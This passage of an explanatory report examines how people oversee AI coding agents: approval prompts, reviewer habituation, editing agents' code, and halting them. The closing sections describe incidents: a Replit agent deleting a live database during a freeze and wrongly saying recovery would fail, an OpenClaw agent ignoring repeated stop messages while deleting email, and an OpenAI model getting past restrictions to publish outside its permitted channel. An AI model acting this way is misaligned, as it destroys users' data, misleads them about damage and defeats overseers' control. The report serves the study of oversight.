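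Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic had advised against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more of the work where a mistake does serious damage. The two groups may also have differed in skill or in the kind of company they worked for.

The figures also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The shares could therefore differ even if the modes were equally safe. As an invented example, suppose that users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and that 24 in each did serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. A stronger test would assign the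 mode at random and count harm across all sessions.

In earlier tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. Whether it improves on a human approver therefore depends on how carefully that person was reviewing actions. Anthropic wrote that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. For someone who was clicking from habit, it is probably a gain. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but he pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier let through and asked for more independent confirmation.

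### Approval in code review

People who review pull requests have more to look at than a single command and usually more time, but they may still become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on public GitHub projects between January and July 2025. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews in total.

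Yu and colleagues compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. When they instead divided each reviewer's history into ten equal parts, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first part to 42.4 percent in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. These rates aren't comparable with Claude Code's 97 percent, because in most of these reviews the reviewer commented without approving or requesting changes.

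About half of the reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, 28 percent approved less often and the rest didn't change. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22 percent, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79, and fell most among the reviewers who began approving more often. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this may only mean that pull requests sat longer in a queue.

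Yu and colleagues interpret the pattern as habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reason would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely. However, they measure inspection by the number of comments, not by time spent reading. A reviewer who reads every line but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

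In January, reviewers on the same projects approved 31 percent of agents' pull requests and 38 percent of people's. By June, they approved agents' pull requests about ten percentage points more often than people's. Greater leniency toward all code doesn't explain this change on its own. The most important alternative explanation is that the agents improved, which would produce the same pattern.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time, since all the agents might have improved over those months. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This is only weak evidence against a general improvement in agents, because a typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, and the count and the date increase together. Experience can also improve the agent's work. A reviewer who assigns tasks to an agent may learn which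 ones it does well and describe them more clearly, and would then be right to approve more of the results.

A measure of code quality, such as the number of faults later found in approved pull requests, would settle the question. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measure. They found that the pull requests weren't getting smaller, but pull requests of the same size can differ in quality.

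Their follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habituation somewhat. It examined the wording of 10,104 comments from the same body of reviews. On average, comments did not become shorter, vaguer or more repetitive over a reviewer's history, as they might have if reviewers had stopped paying attention. Comments at the end were just as likely as those at the beginning to ask for something specific. Individual reviewers' comments did change, but in different directions. The follow-up can't detect habit in approvals with no comment, however, and that is where habit would do the most damage.

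### Habit, trust and the cost of reading

Habituation is a familiar problem from older kinds of automation. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. She noted that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A developer reviewing an agent's permission prompts has the same problem, and she also has to keep responding to them.

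In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later research on automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. They found that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, affects experts as well as beginners, and can't be eliminated by practice alone. Developers usually answer permission prompts in the middle of other work, so telling them to concentrate is unlikely to be enough.

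But "too little" assumes that there is a right amount. Someone who doesn't read every prompt may be making a sensible decision about her time. Reading a prompt pays only if

chance of harm × chance of catching it × loss > cost of reading.

As an invented example, suppose that reading a prompt takes 20 seconds, that approving one prompt in 5,000 would do harm, and that a person who reads them catches half of the harmful ones. On average, she has to read 10,000 prompts to prevent one harm, which takes about 56 hours. Unless the harm would cause more than 56 hours of extra work, she is better off approving everything unread.

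Losing a morning's work on a prototype is a far smaller loss than that, while losing a company's customer database may be a far larger one. A developer could therefore be right to approve prompts without reading them on one project and reckless to do so on another. The kind of request matters just as much. If one deletion request in 50 would do harm, reading them all is worthwhile once the loss from a harmful one exceeds about 33 minutes. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents say they save their attention for deletions and unexpected requests, which is roughly in line with this calculation.

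Reading is harder to justify when people are bad at it. If it caught only 13.6 percent of harmful commands, the loss would have to exceed about 204 hours for reading to be worthwhile. Anthropic's testers presumably included some who didn't read the prompt at all, so those who did must have caught more than that. But a tester with nothing to lose had no reason to read at any catch rate, except perhaps to impress the evaluator. The study may therefore have measured a reasonable response to an artificial situation as well as a failure of attention.

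Even an overseer who makes this calculation sensibly faces two problems. The first is that she spends the time reading, while other people may bear most of the loss from a mistake. If she loses only a tenth as much as her company and its customers do, the total loss has to exceed about 556 hours before reading is worth her time. She could then act in her own interest and still approve far too much. Her employer can change this by giving her time to read, which makes reading less of a burden for her.

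The other problem is that she doesn't know the chance of harm. Suppose she has answered 500 prompts without incident. She had a 90 percent chance of such a run if one prompt in 5,000 is harmful, and a 61 percent chance if one in 1,000 is. Her experience barely helps her tell which rate is right, although the difference should change how much she reads. If she has been approving without reading, she may not even know that the 500 were harmless. When trust rests only on a clean record of this length, it is hard to distinguish from habit, even for the person who has it.

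Yan's simulation gives some reason to doubt that people would review actions more carefully if they were asked less often and only about actions more likely to matter. In one group, a model screened the actions first, so participants saw ten prompts instead of 18, seven of them for actions beyond the task. They blocked 54 percent of these seven, no more than the people who were asked about every action. Another group wrote their own rules in advance, mostly telling the agent to ask, and averaged 11 prompts. When the agent asked about an action beyond the task, these participants approved it two-thirds of the time. With only 18 actions, the simulation can't show whether cutting hundreds of prompts to a handful would restore people's attention.

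## Editing and correcting

The developer in the billing case corrected the agent by telling it to take out the voucher edits and by changing two rounding lines by hand. She could also have discarded part of its work, for instance by keeping the new charging function but not the new test.

A user's corrections to an agent's work leave different traces. When she tells the agent to redo something, her message stays in the session and the agent makes the change. When she edits a file herself, the session may not record the edit. When she discards code, an analyst will notice only by comparing the finished version with what the agent wrote. Researchers who measure pushback count only the corrections, rejections and failure reports that a user sends as messages after the agent has finished a turn.

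### What an edit shows

The developer's edit shows which two lines of the charging function she objected to and what she wanted in their place. A rejection would have shown only that she objected to the function. An analyst can run the original and edited versions and see how customers' bills differ.

The analyst can't see that she made the edit because of the company's rounding rule. A two-line edit could also have fixed an error, such as charging for one day twice, or reflected her taste, such as renaming a variable because she dislikes abbreviations. And if the finance department had changed the rule that afternoon, the agent's code would have been correct when the agent wrote it.

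The double charge is clearly the agent's failure, and the change of rule clearly isn't. The missing rounding rule is harder to classify, because the agent could perhaps have found it elsewhere in the code or asked about it. Whether it counts as a failure depends on how much one expects an agent to find out for itself.

### Following the agent's lines

Studying corrections on a large scale requires both the session and the code it produced. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected both for almost 18,000 sessions between January and September 2026, from 589 users and 707 public code repositories. The users had all chosen to install Entire, an open-source tool that saves a transcript of each session and links it to the resulting commit (a saved set of changes to the project).

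Baumann and colleagues work out which lines are the agent's by replaying its edits. They start with the files as they stood before the session and apply each of the agent's changes in order. After each change, a program compares the file with its previous state and labels the new lines as the agent's. The researchers then check which of those lines appear in the commit. They use two measures:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent wrote

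code survival rate = agent's lines in the commit ÷ agent's lines left when it finished

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and replaces 10 itself. The developer then removes or rewrites another 30, so 60 survive into the commit. Efficiency is the share of all 100 lines that survive, or 60 percent. Survival is the share of the 90 lines the agent left for the developer that survive, or 67 percent.

If the developer had told the agent to delete those 30 lines instead of doing it herself, the committed code would be identical and efficiency would still be 60 percent. But survival would be 100 percent, because all 60 lines that the agent left would be in the commit. The survival rate therefore does not capture corrections that the developer has the agent make. This matters because agents typically replace their own lines after a user has pushed back, as Baumann and colleagues note.

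In the September 2026 version of the dataset, efficiency was 59.4 percent and survival 65.4 percent. These figures imply that agents replaced about 9 percent of the lines they wrote and that people left out or rewrote about 31 percent. Direct rewriting accounts for only about 3 of those 31 percentage points, so people mostly left code out instead of rewriting it.

Developers discard code that is wrong, but they may also discard trial versions or temporary debugging code. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 of them the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, though the check doesn't show why people deleted it. The dataset also misses sessions in which a user abandons everything an agent has produced, because these never reach the public record, so the true share of discarded code is probably higher.

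### Why more code survived in the newer version

The first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, gave lower figures for both surviving code and pushback.

| | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | almost 6,000 | almost 18,000 |
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions using Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Coding efficiency | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Code survival rate | 50.3% | 65.4% |
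| Pushback | 39% | about 46% |

Better agents could explain why more code survived. So could the new mix of projects and agents, or less careful users.

The way people divided the work with their agents also changed. Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the committed code. In human-only sessions, the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. In collaborative sessions, both contributed. In what they call vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99 percent. The term is slightly misleading because it also covers developers who read every line and find nothing to change. Vibe coding sessions made up 41 percent of the total, and their share rose from under 20 percent in February to more than half in recent months.

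In the April release, 59.0 percent of the agent's code survived in vibe-coded sessions, compared with 38.2 percent in collaborative ones. More vibe coding would therefore raise the average, but it can't account for the whole increase. Even if every session had been vibe-coded, the average at April's rates would be 59.0 percent, slightly below the 59.4 percent that Baumann and colleagues found in September.

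The gap between the two kinds of session does not show that vibe-coded work was better. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have produced more suitable code in the vibe-coded sessions or that the users may have examined it less. Part of the gap also follows from the definitions. A session counts as collaborative once the developer has rewritten more than 1 percent of the committed lines, so the vibe-coded group contains only sessions in which people rewrote almost nothing.

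Security checks suggest that people may scrutinize vibe-coded commits too little. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, which searches code for known patterns of weakness, on each project before and after every commit. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones.

A finding is a warning and does not prove that an attacker could get in. A third of the findings concerned one practice, in which a project's automated steps refer to outside code by a label that the code's owner can later point at something else. The comparison also involves very unequal amounts of code, since the rate of 0.13 across all commits is possible only if vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6 percent of the lines. The other commits may include large imported or generated files, which would make their rates look lower.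 Even so, the commits with the most surviving agent code also had the most warnings, so a high survival rate is poor evidence that somebody checked the code.

### What users object to

In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, far more often than they interrupted the agent while it was working. The pushback rate was about the same in every coding mode, so people who let the agent write everything still corrected it. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field. Another sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent reported fixing it.

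The 46 percent figure isn't an error rate, because a user who changes her mind counts as pushing back even if the agent did exactly what she first asked. A language model labelled the prompts, and its instructions for "correction" included changes of requirements, such as "actually, let's do X instead". Work on user interfaces had one of the highest rates, at 74 percent. Some of that may be a matter of taste, since people often don't know how they want a screen to look until they see one.

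The labels are also unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 prompts, and the model agreed with them on whether a prompt was pushback 79 percent of the time. If the model made mistakes at the same rate throughout, the true figure would be about 25 percent if they were all false alarms and about 67 percent if they were all missed cases. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle, but Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

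The increase from 39 to 46 percent is also hard to interpret. Baumann and colleagues report that pushback stayed fairly stable between January and September, so the increase may be due more to the newly added projects, or to some change in how the researchers counted, than to any change in users' behaviour.

Users can push back often and still get good results. In the first release, a model scored each session's success from 0 to 100, and 90 percent of sessions scored at least 50. A user who corrects the agent five times may still get what she wanted, and may have expected to need five attempts.

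Baumann and colleagues also had a model sort sessions by the user's behaviour. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and correct the details, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" change the goal partway through. Nitpickers were the most common. These labels could help an analyst interpret pushback, since nitpickers are usually correcting the agent's work and mind changers may not be. But the model matched the researchers' labels only 69 percent of the time. It was also instructed to favour the nitpicker label for anyone who made specific technical demands, even if that person rarely corrected anything.

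### Editing drafts outside software

Most evidence about edits in other occupations comes from AI systems that write drafts. These systems are not agents, because they take no action themselves, but editing a draft is similar to reviewing an agent's finished work.

Some hospitals use these systems to draft replies to patients' messages. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before sending.

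A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests that reviewers may miss errors even where editing is common. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians failed to correct two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Ninety percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

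The physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the flawed drafts unedited, according to a summary by Epocrates. They must therefore have edited roughly another quarter and left the error in. Someone reading the hospital's records would see that a physician had edited those replies and might conclude that the check had worked.

The study was small, all the physicians worked in one hospital system, and no patient was waiting for an answer. But flawed drafts were probably more common than in real use, which should have helped the physicians stay alert. More than a fifth of the simulated drafts contained an error. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an earlier test in which 7.1 percent of GPT-4's drafts could have put a patient at risk if a physician had sent them unedited.

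Clinicians correct some kinds of text better than others. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A drafted reply is harder for a doctor to check than her own dictation, because she knows what she said but has to work out what the reply should have included. The review notes that omissions are particularly hard to spot.

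A draft also influences the person who edits it. In the GPT-4 test, the replies physicians edited were closer in length and content to the AI's drafts than to replies physicians wrote themselves. The edits therefore show what the physicians were unwilling to send, but not what they would have written without a draft. Some of the text they kept may have been better than what they would have written, and some merely tolerable to them.

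Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians, and reports that editing AI replies may take physicians longer than writing their own. A physician in a hurry may be tempted to avoid editing by discarding a draft that was nearly right or by sending one that still has mistakes.

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb with 40 customer-support workers and more than 5,000 cases. The "agent" in the title is the human worker. The AI system finds relevant company documents and drafts two replies, but the worker answers the customer. She also records which draft she prefers, whether she would use it and why, which documents were relevant, and what information was missing.

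Zhao and colleagues recorded workers' reasons, which code edits usually lack, but left measuring how much the workers changed the drafts to future work. The reasons are not fully reliable. When reviewers compared what workers had said about using a draft with what they sent, the two agreed about 78 percent of the time. In one kind of mismatch, a worker rejected a draft for its formatting and then used the same formatting in her own reply.

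### Learning from corrections

Companies can use corrections to train a model. Airbnb's system turns the workers' judgments into pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. Gathering these judgments during live work cut the time needed to collect them and update the models from three months to weeks. The replies' helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713 on a scale from 0 to 1, and workers used the drafts 4.5 percent more often.

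In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on replies that workers had called clearly better than the alternative. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation score, which measures how far it relied on the same documents as the workers, fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they used only preferred replies that workers had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137. A worker can prefer one reply to another without being willing to send either, so preference alone is a weak guide to what a good reply contains.

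Zhao and colleagues also used an AI filter to remove doubtful examples, including those where a worker's judgment seemed to conflict with her reply. The filter removed about a third of the examples before they trained the model that writes the replies. Without the filter, the citation score was 0.112 instead of 0.131, while helpfulness barely changed.

It also helps to ask workers for some reasons immediately. When workers flagged missing information while handling a case, reviewers agreed with them 76.5 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent when they flagged it afterwards. The delay made little difference for the other judgments. Missing information distinguished the developer's rounding edit from the correction of an error, so a company that wants to learn from such edits has reason to ask about them promptly.

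Companies can also respond to corrections by changing the prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each message, instead of retraining the model. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4 percent of the AI's drafts overall. Use rose from 12 to 20 percent after refinements to the prompt. The system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, so an unused draft was not necessarily a bad one. If the hospital treated each unused draft as a rejection, it would mostly learn which messages needed no reply.

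A standing instruction is a safer way to use the rounding edit than training on it. If the developer adds the company's rule to the agent's instructions for that project, the agent can follow it only on that project. If a model developer trained on the edit as an example of bad code replaced by good code, the model might learn to round only monthly totals, even for companies that want each day rounded. An instruction can go out of date, but the people on the project can read and change it.

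Training on uncorrected work is riskier still. If a hospital trained a model on every reply its physicians sent, treating each as a good example, the model would learn to repeat any errors the physicians had missed. If a company trained a coding agent to maximise code survival, the agent could improve its score by writing code that developers want or code that they are less likely to inspect.

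## Halting an agent

People use "stopping the agent" to describe several kinds of halt, some of which need more authority than others and affect far more work. When the developer in the billing case saw the agent editing the voucher code, she pressed Escape and ended that turn. She could have done less by refusing a single edit, or more by closing the session and repairing the billing function herself. Her employer could have gone further and taken Claude Code away from everyone.

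Refusing a permission prompt or cancelling a running command stops one action, but the agent may try another way to get the same result. Interrupting a turn stops all work on the current request. A user can also abandon the session, perhaps to start a new one or do the job by hand. She doesn't have to press anything to do this, so a log may show only that her messages stopped. An organisation can withdraw the deployment by taking the agent out of service or cutting off everyone's access. Individual users can seldom do this, but it is the only kind of halt that protects people in other sessions from the same fault.

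Interruptions are much easier to count than abandoned sessions. In SWE-chat, an interruption leaves a marker in the log, but abandoned sessions are missing. The captured sessions average 73.2 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if users had abandoned a fifth of all sessions, and each of those scored zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

Some recorded interruptions are closer to refusals. In 14.7 percent of SWE-chat's interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call presented a finished plan. Such calls make up only 0.1 percent of all tool calls. These users stopped the agent before it started on the plan, so they had little or nothing to undo.

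### How often people interrupt

Anthropic measured interruptions in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the company could follow a session from start to finish and see whether the agent finished a turn, stopped to ask something or was interrupted. For its figures on experience, Anthropic included only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and grouped their sessions by how many earlier sessions the user had had.

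Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, so people who turn off the prompts haven't necessarily given up oversight. It also argues that regulators should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action.

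Anthropic reports a similar pattern in its public API. Humans had some involvement in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. It can't check the second explanation because it can't tell how long API users have been working with agents.

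Like the 73 percent figure for all API calls, both percentages are upper bounds, and they count any kind of human involvement, including approval. They are therefore consistent with people approving less, but are not evidence that people are watching more. On the complex tasks, a third of the calls showed no sign of human involvement.

### Whether experienced users watch more closely

The rise from 5 to 9 percent could have happened without anybody changing their habits. Many people who had 10 sessions never reached 750, and those who did had to average about five sessions a day between September 19 and the study's publication on February 18. These heavy users may have interrupted the agent often from their first week. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of beginners. Following the same people over time would separate a change in habits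 from a change in who was using the product.

Harder tasks could also explain part of the rise. Anthropic found that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex, and it acknowledges that experienced users may take on more challenging work. These users could therefore interrupt more often even if they aren't watching the agent any more closely.

Turning off approval prompts also changes how people object. A developer who sees a prompt for a bad command can refuse it. With auto-approve on, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so her interruption rate rises even if she objects as often as before. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, which added to the effect.

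A rough calculation shows how much this switch would have to explain. Suppose that users interrupt one fixed share of turns in sessions with full auto-approve and a lower fixed share in all other sessions. For the overall rate to rise from 5 to 9 percent as auto-approve goes from 20 to 40 percent of sessions, the two rates would have to be 21 percent and 1 percent:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

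This assumes that both kinds of session contain the same number of turns. A gap that wide is possible, but it seems too wide for the switch to be the only explanation. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much the switch contributes.

Experienced users could also interrupt more of their turns and still stop a smaller share of the agent's actions, if their turns are longer. In the later Anthropic study of expertise, an expert's prompt typically led to 12 actions and a novice's to about five. If turns lengthened by the same amount as users gained experience with Claude Code, a rise from 5 to 9 interruptions per 100 turns would be a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. These numbers are only an illustration, because being good at a task isn't the same as having used Claude Code for months.

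The study shows that many experienced users are present for at least some of the agent's work, since they have to be there to interrupt it. It doesn't show that they watch more closely than beginners or catch a larger share of the mistakes.

### Why people stop the agent, and why it stops itself

Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons for them. The most common were these.

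| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped by itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
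| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change requirements partway through | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The listed reasons cover only 68 percent of the interruptions. The largest group includes both users who supplied missing context, which they may have forgotten to mention, and users who made a correction, perhaps after seeing the agent make a mistake. In another 19 percent, the user wanted to work alone, take the next step or change the requirements, none of which implies a fault in the agent. Slowness could come from the agent or the network, or the user may have been impatient.

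If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as other users, they interrupt about 3 percent of turns to add context or correct something. That figure is a better starting point than their overall interruption rate of 9 percent for estimating how often watching leads to a correction, though it still includes interruptions to add context the user forgot to give.

When an agent stops to ask a question, the overseer has a chance to halt the work even if she hadn't noticed a problem. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it interprets the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at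 the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the number of questions.

An agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect, so the overseer has to catch it on her own. In the billing case, rounding each day's charge looked sensible, so the agent had no reason to ask about it.

### A second count of the same product

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent slightly more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The agent asked in 3.0 to 3.2 percent of turns, depending on how the person and the agent divided the work, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. The rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, so one unusual month can't account for them.

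The most likely explanation is that the two studies counted different things. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, and Baumann and colleagues use it as their example of an agent stopping to ask. Their logs contain 8,601 calls to such tools and about 229,000 user prompts across all agents, or nearly four calls per 100 prompts. That is close enough to 3 percent to suggest that they counted tool calls. Anthropic used a model to classify why each turn ended, so its count could include questions that Claude wrote at the end of a reply, such as "Shall I go ahead?", which SWE-chat would leave out if it counted only tool calls.

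The tasks also differed. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8 percent of turns when users wanted code written or changed, compared with 2.7 percent when they wanted something explained or tested. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, which would lower the average question rate. Anthropic's comparison depends on task complexity, and users with simpler requests would get fewer questions.

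SWE-chat's users were early adopters of Entire, the recording tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from the project that makes it. They interrupted at a rate closer to that of Anthropic's beginners than its experienced users, though early adopters might be expected to behave more like the experienced ones. Missing sessions could be part of the reason, since a user who interrupts an agent and then gives up may leave nothing to publish. SWE-chat's turns were also shorter, with a median of about 20 seconds compared with Anthropic's 45, which left less time to interrupt.

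None of this makes either count wrong, but a company would need to decide what counts as asking before using either study to set a target for how often its agents should ask.

### What a halt needs

To stop an agent in time, an overseer must notice that something is happening, understand that it is wrong, and have the authority to stop it. She also needs a channel that carries her command to the agent, and the command must arrive before the action finishes. The first three conditions resemble Passi and Singh's conditions for catching a mistake. The last two matter most during a halt, because the agent keeps working while she acts.

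It gets harder to notice that an agent needs to be stopped as its turns get longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for that long, and a user who has gone to lunch won't know that she needs to stop the agent, even though in principle she still can.

A person can try to stop an agent by sending the model a message or by using a control outside the model. A message works only if the software delivers it promptly and the model obeys it. Pressing Escape in Claude Code, revoking the agent's password and shutting down the computer it runs on are outside controls, so they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

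The longer it takes to halt an agent, the more damage the agent can do. Suppose an agent takes one action every 4 seconds and its overseer needs 80 seconds to stop it. She might take 50 seconds to look at the screen, 20 to work out what is happening and 10 to find the right control. The agent takes 20 actions in those 80 seconds.

Most of them will probably be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its API sample appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each of the 20 actions has that chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

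1 − (1 − 0.008)^20 ≈ 0.15, or about 15 percent.

If she stops the agent in 40 seconds, it has taken 10 actions by then and the chance falls to about 8 percent. If she still needs 80 seconds but the agent acts every second, it has taken 80 actions and the chance rises to about 47 percent. Faster agents therefore make the same overseer less effective, even if each action is as safe as before.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. An agent emptying a mailbox deletes one message after another, so irreversible actions tend to cluster. In the extreme case, all 20 actions are irreversible in 0.8 percent of halts and none are in the rest. The average would still be 0.16 irreversible actions per halt, but all the harm would come from a few disastrous halts.

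The 0.8 percent figure may also be too low for this purpose. It is an average over all the tool calls Anthropic sampled, most of them routine, whereas people tend to stop an agent when something looks wrong. It also counts each call equally, whether the call deletes one file or a whole database.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was trying out the agent and posting publicly about it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production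 database and called it "unacceptable".

Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent, but even a faster stop button would have made no difference because he found out too late. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he discovered on the ninth day of his experiment that the database was already gone.

The freeze didn't help either, because it was an instruction to an agent that still had the access it needed to ignore it. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and running an application. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* calls this the biggest problem, since a mistake during development could directly affect live business data.

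The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version of the database wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. An overseer who asks an agent how much damage it has done is relying on the system that has just failed. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", which many press reports repeated, also calls for caution, because a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without a reliable record of what caused it.

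The deleted data was recovered, but Heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Masad announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its tools for restoring data and building a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. The separation does the most to prevent a repeat because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

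### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, like Lemkin, had no working channel for halting her agent, though she had the other advantages Lemkin lacked. PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, so she probably knew more about the risks of agents than most users. She had connected OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini at home, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she told it to.

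The agent began deleting messages anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots of the chat, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In a later message, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

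She had noticed the problem and seems to have understood it within about a minute. The inbox was hers, so nobody could dispute her authority. Still, three minutes passed between her first message and her last. At a hypothetical rate of one action every 4 seconds, the agent could have taken 45 actions in that time, and a single command in a loop can delete many emails.

Yue believes the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a conversation when it becomes too long for the model to handle. That would explain why the agent started deleting, but not why the three messages she sent during the deletion failed to stop it. The software may have held those messages until the agent finished its run, or the model may have received them and carried on. In either case, a stop command should go to the program that runs the agent's tools, and it should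 work from wherever the overseer is.

She had also first tested the agent on a smaller "toy" inbox, where it did well enough to earn her trust, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her test couldn't have revealed the fault.

The evidence for this case is thinner than for Replit's, because it consists mainly of Yue's posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails. One command in the screenshots refers to moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

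### OpenAI's pause

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn its staff's access to an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group inside the company had been using. When the model hit a technical restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up.

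In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the public project it was working on instructed contributors to open a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the project's instructions. After about an hour, it got past the restrictions meant to keep it off outside systems and published its results in a pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries.

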